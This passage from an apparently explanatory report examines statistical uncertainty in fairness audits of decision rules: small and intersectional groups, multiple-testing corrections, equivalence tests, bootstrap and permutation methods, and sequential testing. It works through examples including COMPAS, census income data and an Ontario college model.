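The study calls the 6-of-17 result exploratory because this way of dividing the verdicts was chosen after the results were known. The verdicts share records, so they are not independent evidence. The simpler rule of selecting the 17 gaps nearest to 5 points does just as well, since it also captures all six verdicts that changed. Five of the six came from the conventional models. The six changes involved nine combinations of verdict and configuration, and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero in only two of them.

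For the larger language model, the study fixed the rule before scoring any records. The configurations changed 2 of the 5 verdicts whose interval contained the tolerance and none of the other 15. Both changes came from the employment audit in the table, so they add little independent support.

One further test, of the smaller language model, was an exception. At its original threshold, the model had classified fewer than one person in a thousand as employed. When the study used a more realistic threshold, which selected about 46%, FP8 changed 10,214 of 75,763 decisions and cut the equalised odds gap by sex from 7.4 points to 4.6, turning a fail into a pass. The original interval ran from 6.5 to 8.1 points, so sampling error had not put the fail in doubt. FP8 moved the gap by 2.8 points, more than three times the sampling margin. A larger test set would have narrowed the interval but would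 not have made the model less sensitive to FP8.

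## Small groups, many groups and the largest-gap summary

Merging groups can hide a gap between them, so an auditor has good reason to keep groups separate and even to divide them further. A rule might treat women and Black people each acceptably on average while treating Black women badly. But every division leaves fewer people in each group and adds another comparison that chance can distort. We calculated the figures in this section ourselves except where we credit a source.

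### Crossing race, sex and age

The file ProPublica used for its regressions has 6,172 defendants: 3,175 black, 2,103 white, 509 Hispanic, 343 in a category called "other", 31 Asian and 11 Native American. Dividing these six groups by two sexes and three age bands gives 36 combinations. Ferrara and colleagues, who used ProPublica's larger two-year file, found no defendants in two of the combinations.

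Adding attributes multiplies the number of groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a European example in which three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities or localities make 2,592 groups. An audit of 100,000 people would have fewer than 40 per group on average, and many groups would be much smaller.

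Each additional group tested also adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose a rule treats everyone alike and an auditor tests each of the 34 occupied COMPAS groups at the 0.05 level. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the auditor should expect 1.7 false alarms, and if the tests are independent, there is an 83% chance of at least one. With 2,592 groups, the expected number is about 130.

### Why the largest gap is too large

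With many groups, auditors often report only the highest rate minus the lowest, as Fairlearn does. On average over repeated samples, this difference exceeds the population value, unlike a gap between two groups chosen in advance.

Suppose a rule flags 20% of the population in each of ten groups, and an audit samples 100 people from each group. Each observed rate has a standard error of 4 points. The highest observed rate probably includes an upward error and the lowest a downward one, so the gap between them combines both errors. For ten independent, normally distributed errors, the expected distance between the highest and the lowest is 3.08 standard errors. The expected largest gap is therefore about 12 points, although the population gap is zero. The rule would fail a 5-point tolerance more than 99% of the time.

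The bias grows quickly as an auditor divides the same people into more groups. In the next table, the total stays at 1,000 people and the true rate is 20% in every group.

| Number of groups | People in each | Expected gap between highest and lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2 points |
| 5 | 200 | 7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 12 points |
| 20 | 50 | 21 points |
| 40 | 25 | 34 points |

An auditor who compared a rule's largest gap by sex with its largest gap by nationality would nearly always conclude that nationality was the bigger problem, even if the rule used neither.

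A couple of tiny groups can inflate the largest gap as much as dozens of moderate-sized ones. Suppose COMPAS had a false positive rate of 30% in all six racial groups, and 55% of each group did not reoffend. The expected largest gap would still be more than 20 points, about the size of the real gap between black and white defendants. Nearly all of it would come from 17 Asian and six Native American defendants. The real gap between black and white defendants is based on thousands of records and doesn't have this problem, but a reader who saw only "largest gap by race: 21 points" could not tell which kind of gap it was.

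### Measuring the spread without the bias

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six ways of summarising differences among many groups. Two are the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest rates. The others are the largest distance from the average, the mean distance from the average, the variance between groups, and the generalised entropy index, a measure of economic inequality that some fairness software has adopted. In simulations that divided about 5,000 people into between five and 150 groups, all six overestimated the true disparity.

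For the measures that use distances, this happens because a distance cannot be negative. If two groups have equal population rates, an error in either direction pushes their observed rates apart, so the errors cannot cancel over repeated samples.

The variance has the advantage that its bias follows a simple formula:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

In the ten-group example, the true variance is zero and every squared standard error is 4² = 16, so the observed variance will average 16, equivalent to a standard deviation of 4 points among groups that do not differ. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance corrects for this. Lum and colleagues trace the correction to 1954 work by the statistician William Cochran, and note that researchers who combine results from many medical or social studies have long used it. If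 the result is negative, they set it to zero, which brings back a little of the upward bias.

The correction also needs a decent estimate of each standard error. The usual estimate is zero when the rule flags everyone or no one in a group, which is always the case for a group of one. Tiny groups therefore add noise to the variance without adding enough to the correction.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

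An auditor will also want an interval around the corrected variance. Lum and colleagues show that the obvious method, bootstrapping the records and taking the middle 95% of the results, can fail completely.

The trouble is that each resampled rate contains two errors. The observed rate already differs from the population rate by chance, and the resampled rate differs from the observed rate by chance again. Its total variance is

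2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

For a group of 100 with a true rate of 20%, this comes to 31.8 squared points, almost twice the original 16, so subtracting 16 removes only about half of the excess. The "double-corrected" estimator subtracts the whole amount, using each resampled rate in place of p.

They tested the three versions on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups, repeating each scenario 1,000 times. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance.

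| True rates | Group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80% | All 50 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| All 80% | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| From 10% to 90% | All 50 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| From 10% to 90% | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The top two rows are worrying because the ordinary bootstrap reported a disparity every time, even though every group had the same true rate.

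The correction also changed a conclusion on real data. They trained a model to predict high incomes from census records of 48,842 people and tested it on 30% of them. White people made up 86% of the test set, and the oldest of eight age bands made up 0.1%, about 15 people. Without the correction, the intervals for the variance in true positive rates excluded zero for both race and age, so an auditor would have reported clear disparities. With the double correction, both intervals included zero.

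This shows that the uncorrected finding was unreliable, but not that the model treats the groups equally. The variance gives a band of 15 people the same weight as a band of several thousand, so noise from the smallest groups can hide a gap that the data clearly establish. For example, two groups of 2,000 people each might have rates of 20% and 30%, while a third group has only five people. Comparing the first two directly would clearly show that they differ, but an interval for the variance across all three would probably include zero. An auditor who uses the corrected variance should still compare the large groups directly.

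### A test that adapts to the size of the group

Ferrara and colleagues compare each group's selection rate with the rate for everyone else. For each group, they first count the selected and rejected people inside and outside it.

If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses the ordinary large-sample significance test. Otherwise, the auditor uses a Bayesian method, which starts with a prior (a distribution describing which values are plausible before anyone sees the data) and updates it with the counts.

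The prior is a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats every division of the population among the four cells as equally likely. To update it, the auditor adds one to the observed count in each cell, and the new totals define the updated distribution. The auditor then draws thousands of sets of four proportions from that distribution and calculates the gap in selection rates for each set. The middle 95% of these gaps form a credible interval, and the auditor reports a violation if the interval excludes zero.

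One group in the census income data consists of two girls under 18, neither of whom the model selected. The large-sample interval for their gap runs from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a sample of two. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because every resample of the group contains only rejected people. The Bayesian interval, by contrast, runs from −19.0 to +48.8 points.

The exact minimum count at which the procedure switches to the large-sample test matters little. Across all subgroups and 20 random splits of the census data, the procedure found 1,097 violations with a minimum of 30 and 1,098 with a minimum of 10. With a minimum of 1, which sends nearly every group to the large-sample test, it found 1,159.

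### The smallest group that can show a disadvantage

If a group is too small, no result can establish that a rule disadvantages it, even if the rule rejects every member. Ferrara and colleagues plot this minimum size. In their example, a rule rejects 90% of people overall, and a group needs at least 35 members before rejecting all of them would establish a disadvantage.

The number follows from the flat prior. If a rule rejects all n members of a group, the probability that the group's true selection rate is above x is (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹. For the credible interval to lie wholly below everyone else's selection rate of 10%, this probability has to be under 2.5% when x is 0.1:

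0.9ⁿ⁺¹ < 0.025

With 34 people the left side is 0.02503, just too high, and with 35 it is 0.0225. The same calculation, which treats the rate for everyone else as known, gives the limit for other rejection rates.

| Share of everyone else rejected | Smallest group that can show a disadvantage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 70% | 10 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 95% | 71 |
| 99% | 367 |

These minimums apply when a rule selects no one from the group. If a rule selects 10% of everyone else and 5% of the group, an auditor would need about 240 group members for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary large-sample test. Disparities affecting small groups are therefore hardest to detect at selective employers, lenders and universities.

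The limit works differently for favourable treatment. Suppose a group has one member, and the rule selects that person while rejecting 90% of everyone else. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the group's true selection rate is below 10% is only 0.1², or 1%, so the test reports a significant advantage. A fair rule would produce this result 10% of the time, double the intended false alarm rate. The error comes from the prior, which is centred on a selection rate of 50%. The 10% false alarm rate contradicts the paper's statement that the intervals are calibrated for any sample size, at least if calibration means a 5% false alarm rate for a given population.

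A prior closer to the overall rate would reduce the problem, but for the smallest groups the prior would then largely determine the result. When Ferrara and colleagues built a weak prior from the training data, the upper limit for the two girls fell from +48.8 points to +1.4.

They also compared their procedure with a fixed 10-point tolerance on the COMPAS data. For some small groups, the fixed tolerance showed a violation in about half of the 20 random divisions, while their test gave the same result in all 20. This consistency is weak evidence in favor of their test, because a test with almost no power would also give the same result every time.

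### Correcting for many tests

The procedure tests each group separately at the 0.05 level, so false alarms still accumulate when an auditor applies it to every combination. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 34 groups, a p-value must be below 0.05/34, or about 0.0015, to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. That argument also holds for overlapping groups, although Himmelreich and colleagues present the correction as one for independent groups.

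Correcting for multiple tests reduces statistical power. With 34 tests, an auditor needs about twice as many people in each group as with one test to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same gap. With 2,592 tests, the auditor needs more than three times as many.

Holm's method gives the same protection with less loss of statistical power. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and is designed to limit the expected share of false alarms among the reported violations. The auditor finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, then reports that group and every group with a smaller p-value. For p-values of 0.001, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.3, Bonferroni yields one violation, Holm two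 and Benjamini–Hochberg three.

The looser aim suits an audit that decides which groups to investigate further. An audit that accuses someone of discrimination needs the stricter one.

### Hispanic defendants in the COMPAS data

The COMPAS data show what a correction can change. Hamilton's *The Biased Algorithm* compares Hispanic defendants with everyone else in the file of 6,172 defendants and in a smaller file for violent reoffending. It reports dozens of comparisons and concludes that the score is unfair to Hispanic defendants under several definitions of fairness.

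Part of this conclusion would hold after any of the corrections above. The score ranks Hispanic defendants less accurately, with p-values of 0.001 or less for both general and violent reoffending. At the cut-off for a high score, the true positive rate is 14% for Hispanic defendants, less than half the rate for everyone else.

The regression results are weaker. For each scale, Hamilton tested whether Hispanic defendants reoffended less often than others with the same score, and whether each extra point raised their risk by less than it raised others' risk. The four p-values are 0.38, 0.015, 0.04 and 0.143. Hamilton treats the second and third as proof of bias, but neither is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125, and neither is significant under the Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg corrections.

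Some comparisons also depend on very few people. Among defendants with high scores, 57% of Hispanic defendants reoffended, compared with 75% of others. Only about 46 Hispanic defendants had high scores (calculated from the published rates), so the 18-point gap has an interval of roughly 3 to 33 points. The difference between medium and high scores was not significant for Hispanic defendants, and Hamilton infers that the three risk labels do not mark three distinct levels of risk for this group. With only about 46 people in the top category, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

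The observed rate of violent reoffending among Hispanic defendants fell to 0% at a score of 7, rose sharply at 8 and 9, and dropped back to 0% at 10. Hamilton takes this as evidence that the score works badly, but small numbers of defendants at each score would produce the same pattern. If ten people each had a 20% chance of reoffending violently, there would be an 11% chance that none of them did. With five people, the chance would be 33%.

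The file has only 11 Native American defendants, too few to support even this much. If they reoffended at about the overall rate, only six of them would not have reoffended. Their false positive rate would be calculated from those six people, so it could change only in steps of about 17 percentage points.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

An auditor can use a correction for multiple testing to determine which gaps are significant. With simultaneous bounds, the auditor can also see how large each gap could be. John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès developed a method for computing such bounds in fairness audits. Himmelreich and colleagues describe it as using a bootstrap to bound a model's performance on many subpopulations at once.

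To compute such bounds, an auditor generally resamples the records many times. In each resample, they divide every group's error (the resampled rate minus the observed rate) by its standard error and keep the largest result. The 95th percentile of these largest results then replaces 1.96 in every group's interval. For ten separate groups, this percentile is about 2.8, so the interval for a rate of 20% in a group of 100 widens from ±7.8 to ±11.2 points.

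In 95% of audits, all the intervals built this way contain their population values. The auditor can therefore pick out the worst of all the groups and still trust its interval, which ordinary intervals do not allow. Overlapping groups need a smaller multiplier than Bonferroni would give, because the errors for groups such as "women" and "women over 45" are correlated.

The bootstrap failed in Lum and colleagues' example because it resampled a summary that was already biased upwards. Here the auditor uses it only to estimate the typical size of the errors in the individual rates, which it does well unless groups are tiny. In a group where the rule flags nobody, every resample gives the same rate and the estimated error is zero, so the smallest groups still need another method.

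### Pulling small groups towards the average

Partial pooling replaces each group's observed rate with a compromise between that rate and the average of all groups. In its simplest form, the weight on the group's own rate is

τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups. A large group has a small standard error and keeps almost all of its own rate. A small group moves most of the way to the average. The corrected variance from Lum and colleagues is an estimate of τ², so the two ideas fit together. In the example of ten identical groups, that estimate would usually be close to zero, pooling would pull all ten rates together, and most of the false 12-point gap would vanish.

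Pooled estimates usually have a smaller average error across many groups than raw estimates do. But pooling, like cross-prior smoothing, can hide a real gap.

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict which new students at a college in Ontario would complete their programmes, so that advisers could contact those at risk. They tested it on 42,138 students, of whom 42 were in a category called "Unknown Gender", which combines students with non-binary identities, students who declined to answer and students with missing data.

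The published rates imply that 18 of the 42 succeeded. The model correctly predicted success for 12 of those 18, a true positive rate of 66.7%, compared with 96.6% for women and 93.1% for men. It marked the other six as at risk.

The bootstrap interval for the 66.7% runs from 43% to 88%, so the true rate is very uncertain, but there is strong evidence that it is lower than men's. If the two rates were equal, 12 or fewer correct predictions out of 18 would happen about 0.1% of the time. That is low enough to remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for the study's nine demographic groups and two error rates.

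Pooling nearly erases this finding. The average rate for women and men is about 95%, and the two differ by only 3.5 points, so an analyst might reasonably set τ at 3 points. The small group's standard error is 11 points, so its observed rate gets a weight of only 7%. Its pooled estimate is 93%, which reduces the gap from 28 points to 2. With τ at 10 points, the gap would be 13. It is hard to tell from three groups which value of τ is right, so whether the report mentions a disparity depends on the analyst's assumption.

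More elaborate models pull each group's estimate towards what its race, sex and age would separately predict, instead of towards one overall average. This is better for most groups. But analysts usually examine Black women separately because they suspect that Black women are treated worse than race and sex separately predict, and the model shrinks that extra difference.

One of the six fairness methods that McConvey and colleagues tried fits a separate adjustment for each gender and, when a group is small, pools its data with data from the larger groups. This method changed nothing for the 42 students at the college. Three other methods raised the students' true positive rate from 66.7% to 72.2%, a difference of one student.

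### Leaving small groups out

Many auditors avoid these difficulties by setting a minimum group size. A minimum of 100, the size below which McConvey and colleagues advise caution, would have removed the 42 students from the audit. A threshold based on share, such as the 2% that New York City allows, would also have removed them, because they make up 0.1% of the test data. Either rule would have excluded the gender category with the lowest true positive rate, and the college would have had no reason to look into it.

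Another approach keeps small groups but gives them less weight. In 2018, Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed a measure that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard of fairness for the people most likely to need protection. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data has no protection, since even a gap of 100 percentage points would pass. The measure also discourages data collection. If a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for one group, the weighted gap is 0.007 when the group makes up 1% of the records and 0.14 when it makes up 20%. An auditor who gathered more data on the group would therefore make the same model look worse.

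Himmelreich and colleagues ask instead whether a model is accurate enough for every group, and they offer two ways to decide. An "optimist" accepts the model unless the data show that its accuracy for some group falls below the standard. A "pessimist" accepts it only if the data show that it meets the standard for every group. A model passes the optimist's test easily for small groups, which rewards a developer for knowing little about them. The pessimist's test rejects the model when the developer knows too little about a group, but a handful of people can then determine the result.

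In their COMPAS example, the models were 94% accurate for six Native American men aged 25 to 45, and that group set the pessimist's limit for the whole data set at 79%. They measured accuracy partly on the training records, so the percentages only illustrate the method. The formula also understates the uncertainty when a small group has no errors. Had the models been right about all six men every time, the estimated standard error would have been zero and the limit 100%, whereas an exact calculation for six correct predictions out of six gives a lower limit of 61%.

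Neither burden of proof suits every audit, but excluding small groups is hard to defend. An auditor can publish the counts for every group, subject to privacy, and give verdicts only for groups large enough to support one. The limit that Ferrara and colleagues calculate is a better guide than a fixed minimum because it takes the selection rate into account. For groups below that limit, their test for disadvantage can only return "no significant violation", so the auditor should report that the data cannot settle the question.

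That entry should lead to more work. The Ontario college had 154 students of unknown gender, but three-quarters of the data went to training and calibrating the model. Cross-validation would use all 154 as test cases and cut the standard error of the true positive rate from 11 points to about 6, although the result would describe the training method instead of one finished model. Staff could also read the files of the six students whom the model wrongly marked as at risk. With so few files, this would take an afternoon, and it might reveal a cause, such as a missing field that the model treats as a warning sign.

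## Tests and reports that state their uncertainty

When an audit covers few people, its verdict can depend mostly on the auditor's starting assumption. A significance test assumes that the groups are treated equally until the data show otherwise, so a rule that treats them unequally can easily pass if the sample is small. This is why an employer with a true impact ratio of 0.7 could pass 94% of audits of 20 applicants. An equivalence test assumes a disparity at least as large as the tolerance, and a rule passes only if the data show otherwise. With a small sample, even a fair rule may fail.

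*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the choice of starting hypothesis as a choice about who bears the burden of proof. If the starting hypothesis is that a system complies, the auditor has to prove a violation, whereas under the opposite hypothesis the provider has to prove compliance. We calculated the figures below for COMPAS and for invented examples ourselves, except where we credit a source.

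### Two one-sided tests

The usual equivalence test is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which drug regulators have used since the 1980s to check that a generic drug acts like the original. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) proposes TOST as the decision rule for audits of insurance and loan prices.

For a tolerance δ, the auditor tests two hypotheses: that the population gap is δ or more in one direction, and that it is δ or more in the other. The rule passes only if the data reject both at the 0.05 level, which requires

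(δ − gap) / SE > 1.645 and (δ + gap) / SE > 1.645

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided. The population gap cannot lie outside both limits at once, so the chance of wrongly passing a rule stays at 5%.

In ProPublica's counts, the positive predictive value (PPV) of COMPAS is 3.8 points higher for black defendants, with a standard error of 1.98 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, we can easily reject the hypothesis that PPV is at least 5 points higher for white defendants, but not that it is at least 5 points higher for black defendants (p = 0.28). The 90% interval for the gap runs from 0.6 to 7.1 points, which extends beyond the tolerance, so the audit does not establish equivalence. The ordinary two-sided test does not establish a difference at the 5% level either (p =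 0.052).

An auditor can allow a third verdict, undecided, alongside pass and fail. A gap passes if its 90% interval lies entirely inside the tolerance limits, fails if the interval lies entirely beyond one of them, and is undecided otherwise.

| COMPAS metric | Gap (points) | 90% interval | Significance test at 0.05 | Verdict at a 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 21.4 | 18.7 to 24.0 | Significant | Outside |
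| False negative rate | 19.7 | 16.6 to 22.9 | Significant | Outside |
| Positive predictive value | 3.8 | 0.6 to 7.1 | Not significant | Undecided |
| Negative predictive value | 6.1 | 3.4 to 8.9 | Significant | Undecided |

The gap in negative predictive values is almost certainly not zero, but the data do not show whether it is larger than 5 points.

Choi and colleagues warn against reading a nonsignificant p-value as proof of fairness, yet they suggest that an auditor might cautiously interpret a model as fair when a wide interval contains zero. Such a result is better described as undecided, because a wide interval also includes large gaps between groups.

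### How much data a pass requires

A small group cannot pass an equivalence test even if its observed rate exactly matches the comparison group's. Suppose an employer selects 30% of a very large comparison group, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The second group needs about 230 members before an observed rate of 30% gives an interval narrow enough to pass. It needs about 720 members to have an 80% chance of passing when the population rates are equal.

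Huang and Hooker give a general formula for planning. For an 80% chance of passing, it requires a standard error no larger than

(δ − assumed gap) / (1.645 + 0.84)

The formula gives too small a sample when the assumed gap is zero. Sampling error can then push the estimate towards either limit, but the formula accounts for only one, so the actual probability of passing is 60%. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 corrects this and, for two groups with PPVs of 60%, raises the required number of flagged people in each group from about 1,190 to about 1,640.

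ProPublica's data included 2,174 flagged black defendants but only 854 flagged white ones. If the two population PPVs were equal, an audit with those counts would have a 62% chance of showing that the gap was below 5 points. If the population gap were 3.8 points, an auditor would need about 18 times as many records, or 110,000 defendants, for an 80% chance of showing this.

### Who pays for "undecided"

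An inconclusive result counts as a pass under a significance test, so the people subject to the rule bear the risk that it is unfair. It does not count as a pass under an equivalence test, so the rule's owner has to collect more data or withdraw the rule. Huang and Hooker argue that the firm should bear the burden of an inconclusive result because it controls the system. In their protocol, "insufficient information" is not a pass and leads to more data collection or to a procedure agreed in advance.

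This is convincing for an insurer, which can produce thousands of price quotes at almost no cost. It is harder on an employer that gets 20 applicants a year from a group and would need more than 11 years to reach 230. The hiring tool's vendor could reach that number much sooner by pooling records from hundreds of employers, though the result would describe the tool's average behaviour and not its effect at one firm. It seems fairer to put the burden on whoever can most easily get the records and to set a deadline, since without one an undecided verdict has the same effect as a pass.

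The burden of proof should also depend on the purpose of the audit. A regulator can reasonably ask for proof that a tool is within tolerance before approving it for use, but should have to prove that the tool is outside tolerance before imposing a fine.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* makes a related distinction between certifying a violation and screening for one. Its certification test wrongly declares a violation at most 5% of the time in large samples. Its two screening tests allow more false alarms near the tolerance, with rates of about 9% and 13% at the paper's settings when the disparity is exactly at the tolerance. In one simulation with 1,000 records divided among 26 groups, half the groups exceeded the tolerance. The more sensitive screening test found 58% of the violations, and the certification test found 19%. However, 16% of the screening test's flags were false, compared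 with 4% of the certification test's.

The paper also applies its certification test to the COMPAS PPV gap. It reports with 90% confidence that the gap is at least 2.51 points, which is enough to certify a violation of a 1-point tolerance but not of a 3-point one. That bound treats the white defendants' PPV as known exactly, although sampling error in their PPV accounts for 73% of the variance of the gap. Including both groups' sampling errors lowers the bound to 1.3 points at 90% confidence and 0.6 points at 95%. The paper certifies a violation of the 1-point tolerance at both confidence levels, but these lower bounds support it only at 90%.

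### The bootstrap

TOST requires a standard error, and some metrics have no simple formula for one. For those metrics, the auditor can use the bootstrap, which repeatedly samples from the audit's records. The auditor draws records at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recomputes the metric. After repeating this thousands of times, the auditor takes the middle 90% of the results as the interval.

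The method works for almost any metric, but the resampling has to copy the way the data arose. If each patient has several hospital encounters, the auditor should draw patients and keep all of each patient's encounters together. *Same Model, Different People* originally planned to draw encounters but switched to patients. For its larger language model, sampling error left five of 20 verdicts unsettled before the switch and six after it.

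The width of a bootstrap interval also depends on the size of each resample. Choi and colleagues used the bootstrap to compare how well their graduation model ranked women and men. The difference in AUC was 0.032, with a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.069. Each resample contained 3,630 students, the size of the full data set, although they had kept only 30% of the students for testing. A standard approximation gives the same width for 3,630 students, but for the roughly 1,090 test students the margin would be nearly twice as wide, at about ±0.07.

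As described earlier, the bootstrap also fails for groups in which the rule flags no one, and for summaries such as the largest gap among many groups.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates how large a gap would appear if group membership made no difference. The auditor shuffles the group labels among the records, recomputes the gap, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the one in the original data.

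DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, explain why shuffling group labels across everyone can test the wrong hypothesis. The shuffle assumes that the two groups are alike in every respect, including their features and how common the outcome is. An auditor usually wants to test something narrower, such as whether the false positive rates are equal. Groups with equal false positive rates can differ in other ways, and those differences can make the test reject equality too often.

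Suppose group A has 4,000 people, of whom 20% have the outcome, and group B has 1,000, of whom 50% have it. Group B's false positive rate is based on the 500 members without the outcome. When the auditor shuffles all 5,000 group labels, the new group B contains about 740 people without the outcome, so its false positive rate varies less than the real group's does. The gaps between the shuffled groups therefore tend to be too small, and a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has one of about 9%. If 80% of group B had the outcome, the false alarm rate would be 25%.

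For a false positive rate, the auditor can keep both denominators fixed by shuffling group labels only among people without the outcome. For PPV, the auditor shuffles only among people the rule flagged. Shuffling race among the 3,028 flagged COMPAS defendants is equivalent to Fisher's exact test and gives a p-value of about 0.055.

Restricted shuffling isn't enough for the AUC, because two groups can have the same AUC with differently distributed scores. DiCiccio and colleagues instead divide the gap by its estimated standard error, both in the real data and in every shuffle. In large samples, this "Studentized" gap follows the same standard normal distribution whether or not the groups are otherwise alike. Their proof that the test is valid for the AUC holds only as the samples grow. They also report that some open-source fairness software uses permutation tests that are invalid for their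 stated purpose.

Even a valid permutation test only tests whether the gap is zero. It shuffles group labels to simulate groups with no gap, so its p-value does not directly show whether the gap is below 5 points.

### Adding records whose outcomes are unknown

Auditors often have many more scores than outcomes, because a score can be calculated immediately but it takes two years to learn whether a defendant reoffends. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, use the records without outcomes to reduce the uncertainty in fairness metrics.

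Their method first uses the records with known outcomes to estimate the probability of the outcome at each score in each group. In one group, for example, a score of 0.7 might correspond to a 60% probability. The method then uses these estimates to convert every other person's score into a probability. Suppose three people have probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the rule flags the first two. The expected number with the outcome is 1.6 among all three and 1.4 among the two flagged, so the estimated true positive rate is 1.4/1.6, or 87.5%.

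The conversion is itself uncertain, so the method draws many plausible versions of it and repeats the calculation for each, producing a probability distribution for the gap. An auditor can use such a distribution to see how likely the gap is to be within tolerance, which a p-value does not show. For the COMPAS PPV gap, a Bayesian calculation with flat priors and only the known outcomes gives about a 72% probability that the gap is below 5 points.

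To show why extra records are useful, Ji and colleagues simulate an audit in which the smaller group makes up 20% of the data, 20% of each group has the outcome, and the true positive rates are 95% and 90%. Estimating the gap between those rates to within 1 percentage point, with 95% probability, takes at least 96,000 records with known outcomes. They conclude that ordinary estimates are unreliable unless the data set is unrealistically large. That conclusion depends on the 1-point precision they require, since estimating the same gap to within 5 points takes only about 3,900 records.

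The COMPAS example from Ji and colleagues uses a prediction model trained on the Broward County data, not the COMPAS score itself. In a poster on the work, they report that using only ten known outcomes gave an error of 20% in the true positive rate, and that adding about 2,000 records without outcomes cut the error to 5%.

That is a large improvement, but with only ten outcomes the method relies mostly on its starting assumptions about what the scores mean. Ji and colleagues prove that the error in the average estimate of the gap is at most the sum of the two groups' errors in converting scores to probabilities. If the conversion is wrong by 3 points on average in each group, the gap could be wrong by as much as 6. Extra scores do not reduce this error, so they can produce a narrow interval around a wrong value. The method also assumes that the two groups' conversions are similar. When data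 are scarce, this assumption pulls the conversions together and, as with partial pooling, can hide a real difference.

Another assumption is that people with known outcomes are typical of everyone else. This fails for a lender, who learns whether approved applicants repay but not whether rejected ones would have.

### Bernstein bounds

An auditor who is paying people to label records needs to know how many labels to buy. The Bernstein bound that Ethayarajh uses gives a cautious answer. The inputs are the largest possible cost of a wrong decision, the smaller group's share γ of the population, and the variance σ² of each record's contribution to the gap. With a maximum cost of 1, showing with 95% confidence that a gap of size d is not zero requires more than

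3.69 × [2σ² + 2d/(3γ)] / d²

records. With d = 0.05, two equal groups and the largest possible variance, this gives the 11,903 examples mentioned earlier. The largest data set then available for the purpose had 3,160, enough to establish only a gap of 9.75 points or more.

This caution makes the intervals wider. In Ethayarajh's test on language data, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it every time, even with 100 examples. For the selection rates in the fictional audit, the bound gives a margin of about ±20 points, twice the ordinary ±10. The guarantee also requires knowing the variance, or at least an upper limit on it. An auditor who estimates the variance from a small sample loses part of the protection that justified the wider interval.

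### Audits that continue while the rule is in use

A company that checks its tool every month has many chances to raise a false alarm. If an auditor tests a fair rule at the 0.05 level after each of ten equal batches, each time on all the data collected so far, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19%. If the testing continues indefinitely, a significant result is certain to occur eventually.

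*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) proposes a sequential test, which remains valid however often the auditor checks the results. An imaginary gambler bets that the system is unfair, and the auditor tracks the gambler's money. The gambler makes no profit on average if the system is fair, but the money tends to grow if it is unfair, so the auditor rejects fairness once the total crosses a set threshold.

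In a simple version, the gambler starts with $1 and the auditor compares one person from each group at a time. The money grows by 26% when the rule flags only the person from group B, shrinks by 26% when it flags only the person from group A, and otherwise stays the same. If both groups have the same flag rate, the average amount stays at $1, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. An auditor who raises an alarm only at $20 can therefore check after every pair and still have a false alarm rate of no more than 5%.

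With false positive rates of 20% and 30%, the gambler would need about 225 pairs on average to reach $20. The 26% stake is best for those rates, and an auditor who does not know them in advance would usually need more pairs. Group B in the fictional audit has only 60 people without the outcome.

A sequential test of exact equality will eventually detect trivial gaps, just as an ordinary test does in a huge sample. The auditor can prevent this by charging the gambler the tolerance on every bet, so that the money grows on average only if the gap exceeds the tolerance. A lack of growth does not prove that the rule is fair. If the rule is fair for years and then becomes unfair, the gambler may have lost most of the money by then, which delays the alarm. Restarting the game at intervals helps, provided the auditor counts each restart as a new test.

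The same problem arises when an auditor responds to an undecided verdict by collecting more data, as Huang and Hooker recommend. If the gap is exactly at the tolerance and the auditor doubles the sample and tests again after failing to get a pass, the chance of a wrong pass rises from 5% to about 8%. An auditor who plans to allow a second test therefore has to set a stricter significance level for each test.

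### What the report should contain

The most useful part of an audit report is a table showing how many people in each group the rule flagged and how many had the outcome. A reader who disagrees with the auditor's tolerance or test can use these counts to apply another. ProPublica's published counts made it possible to calculate the intervals its article left out. The report should also give an interval for each gap and state the method used to calculate it.

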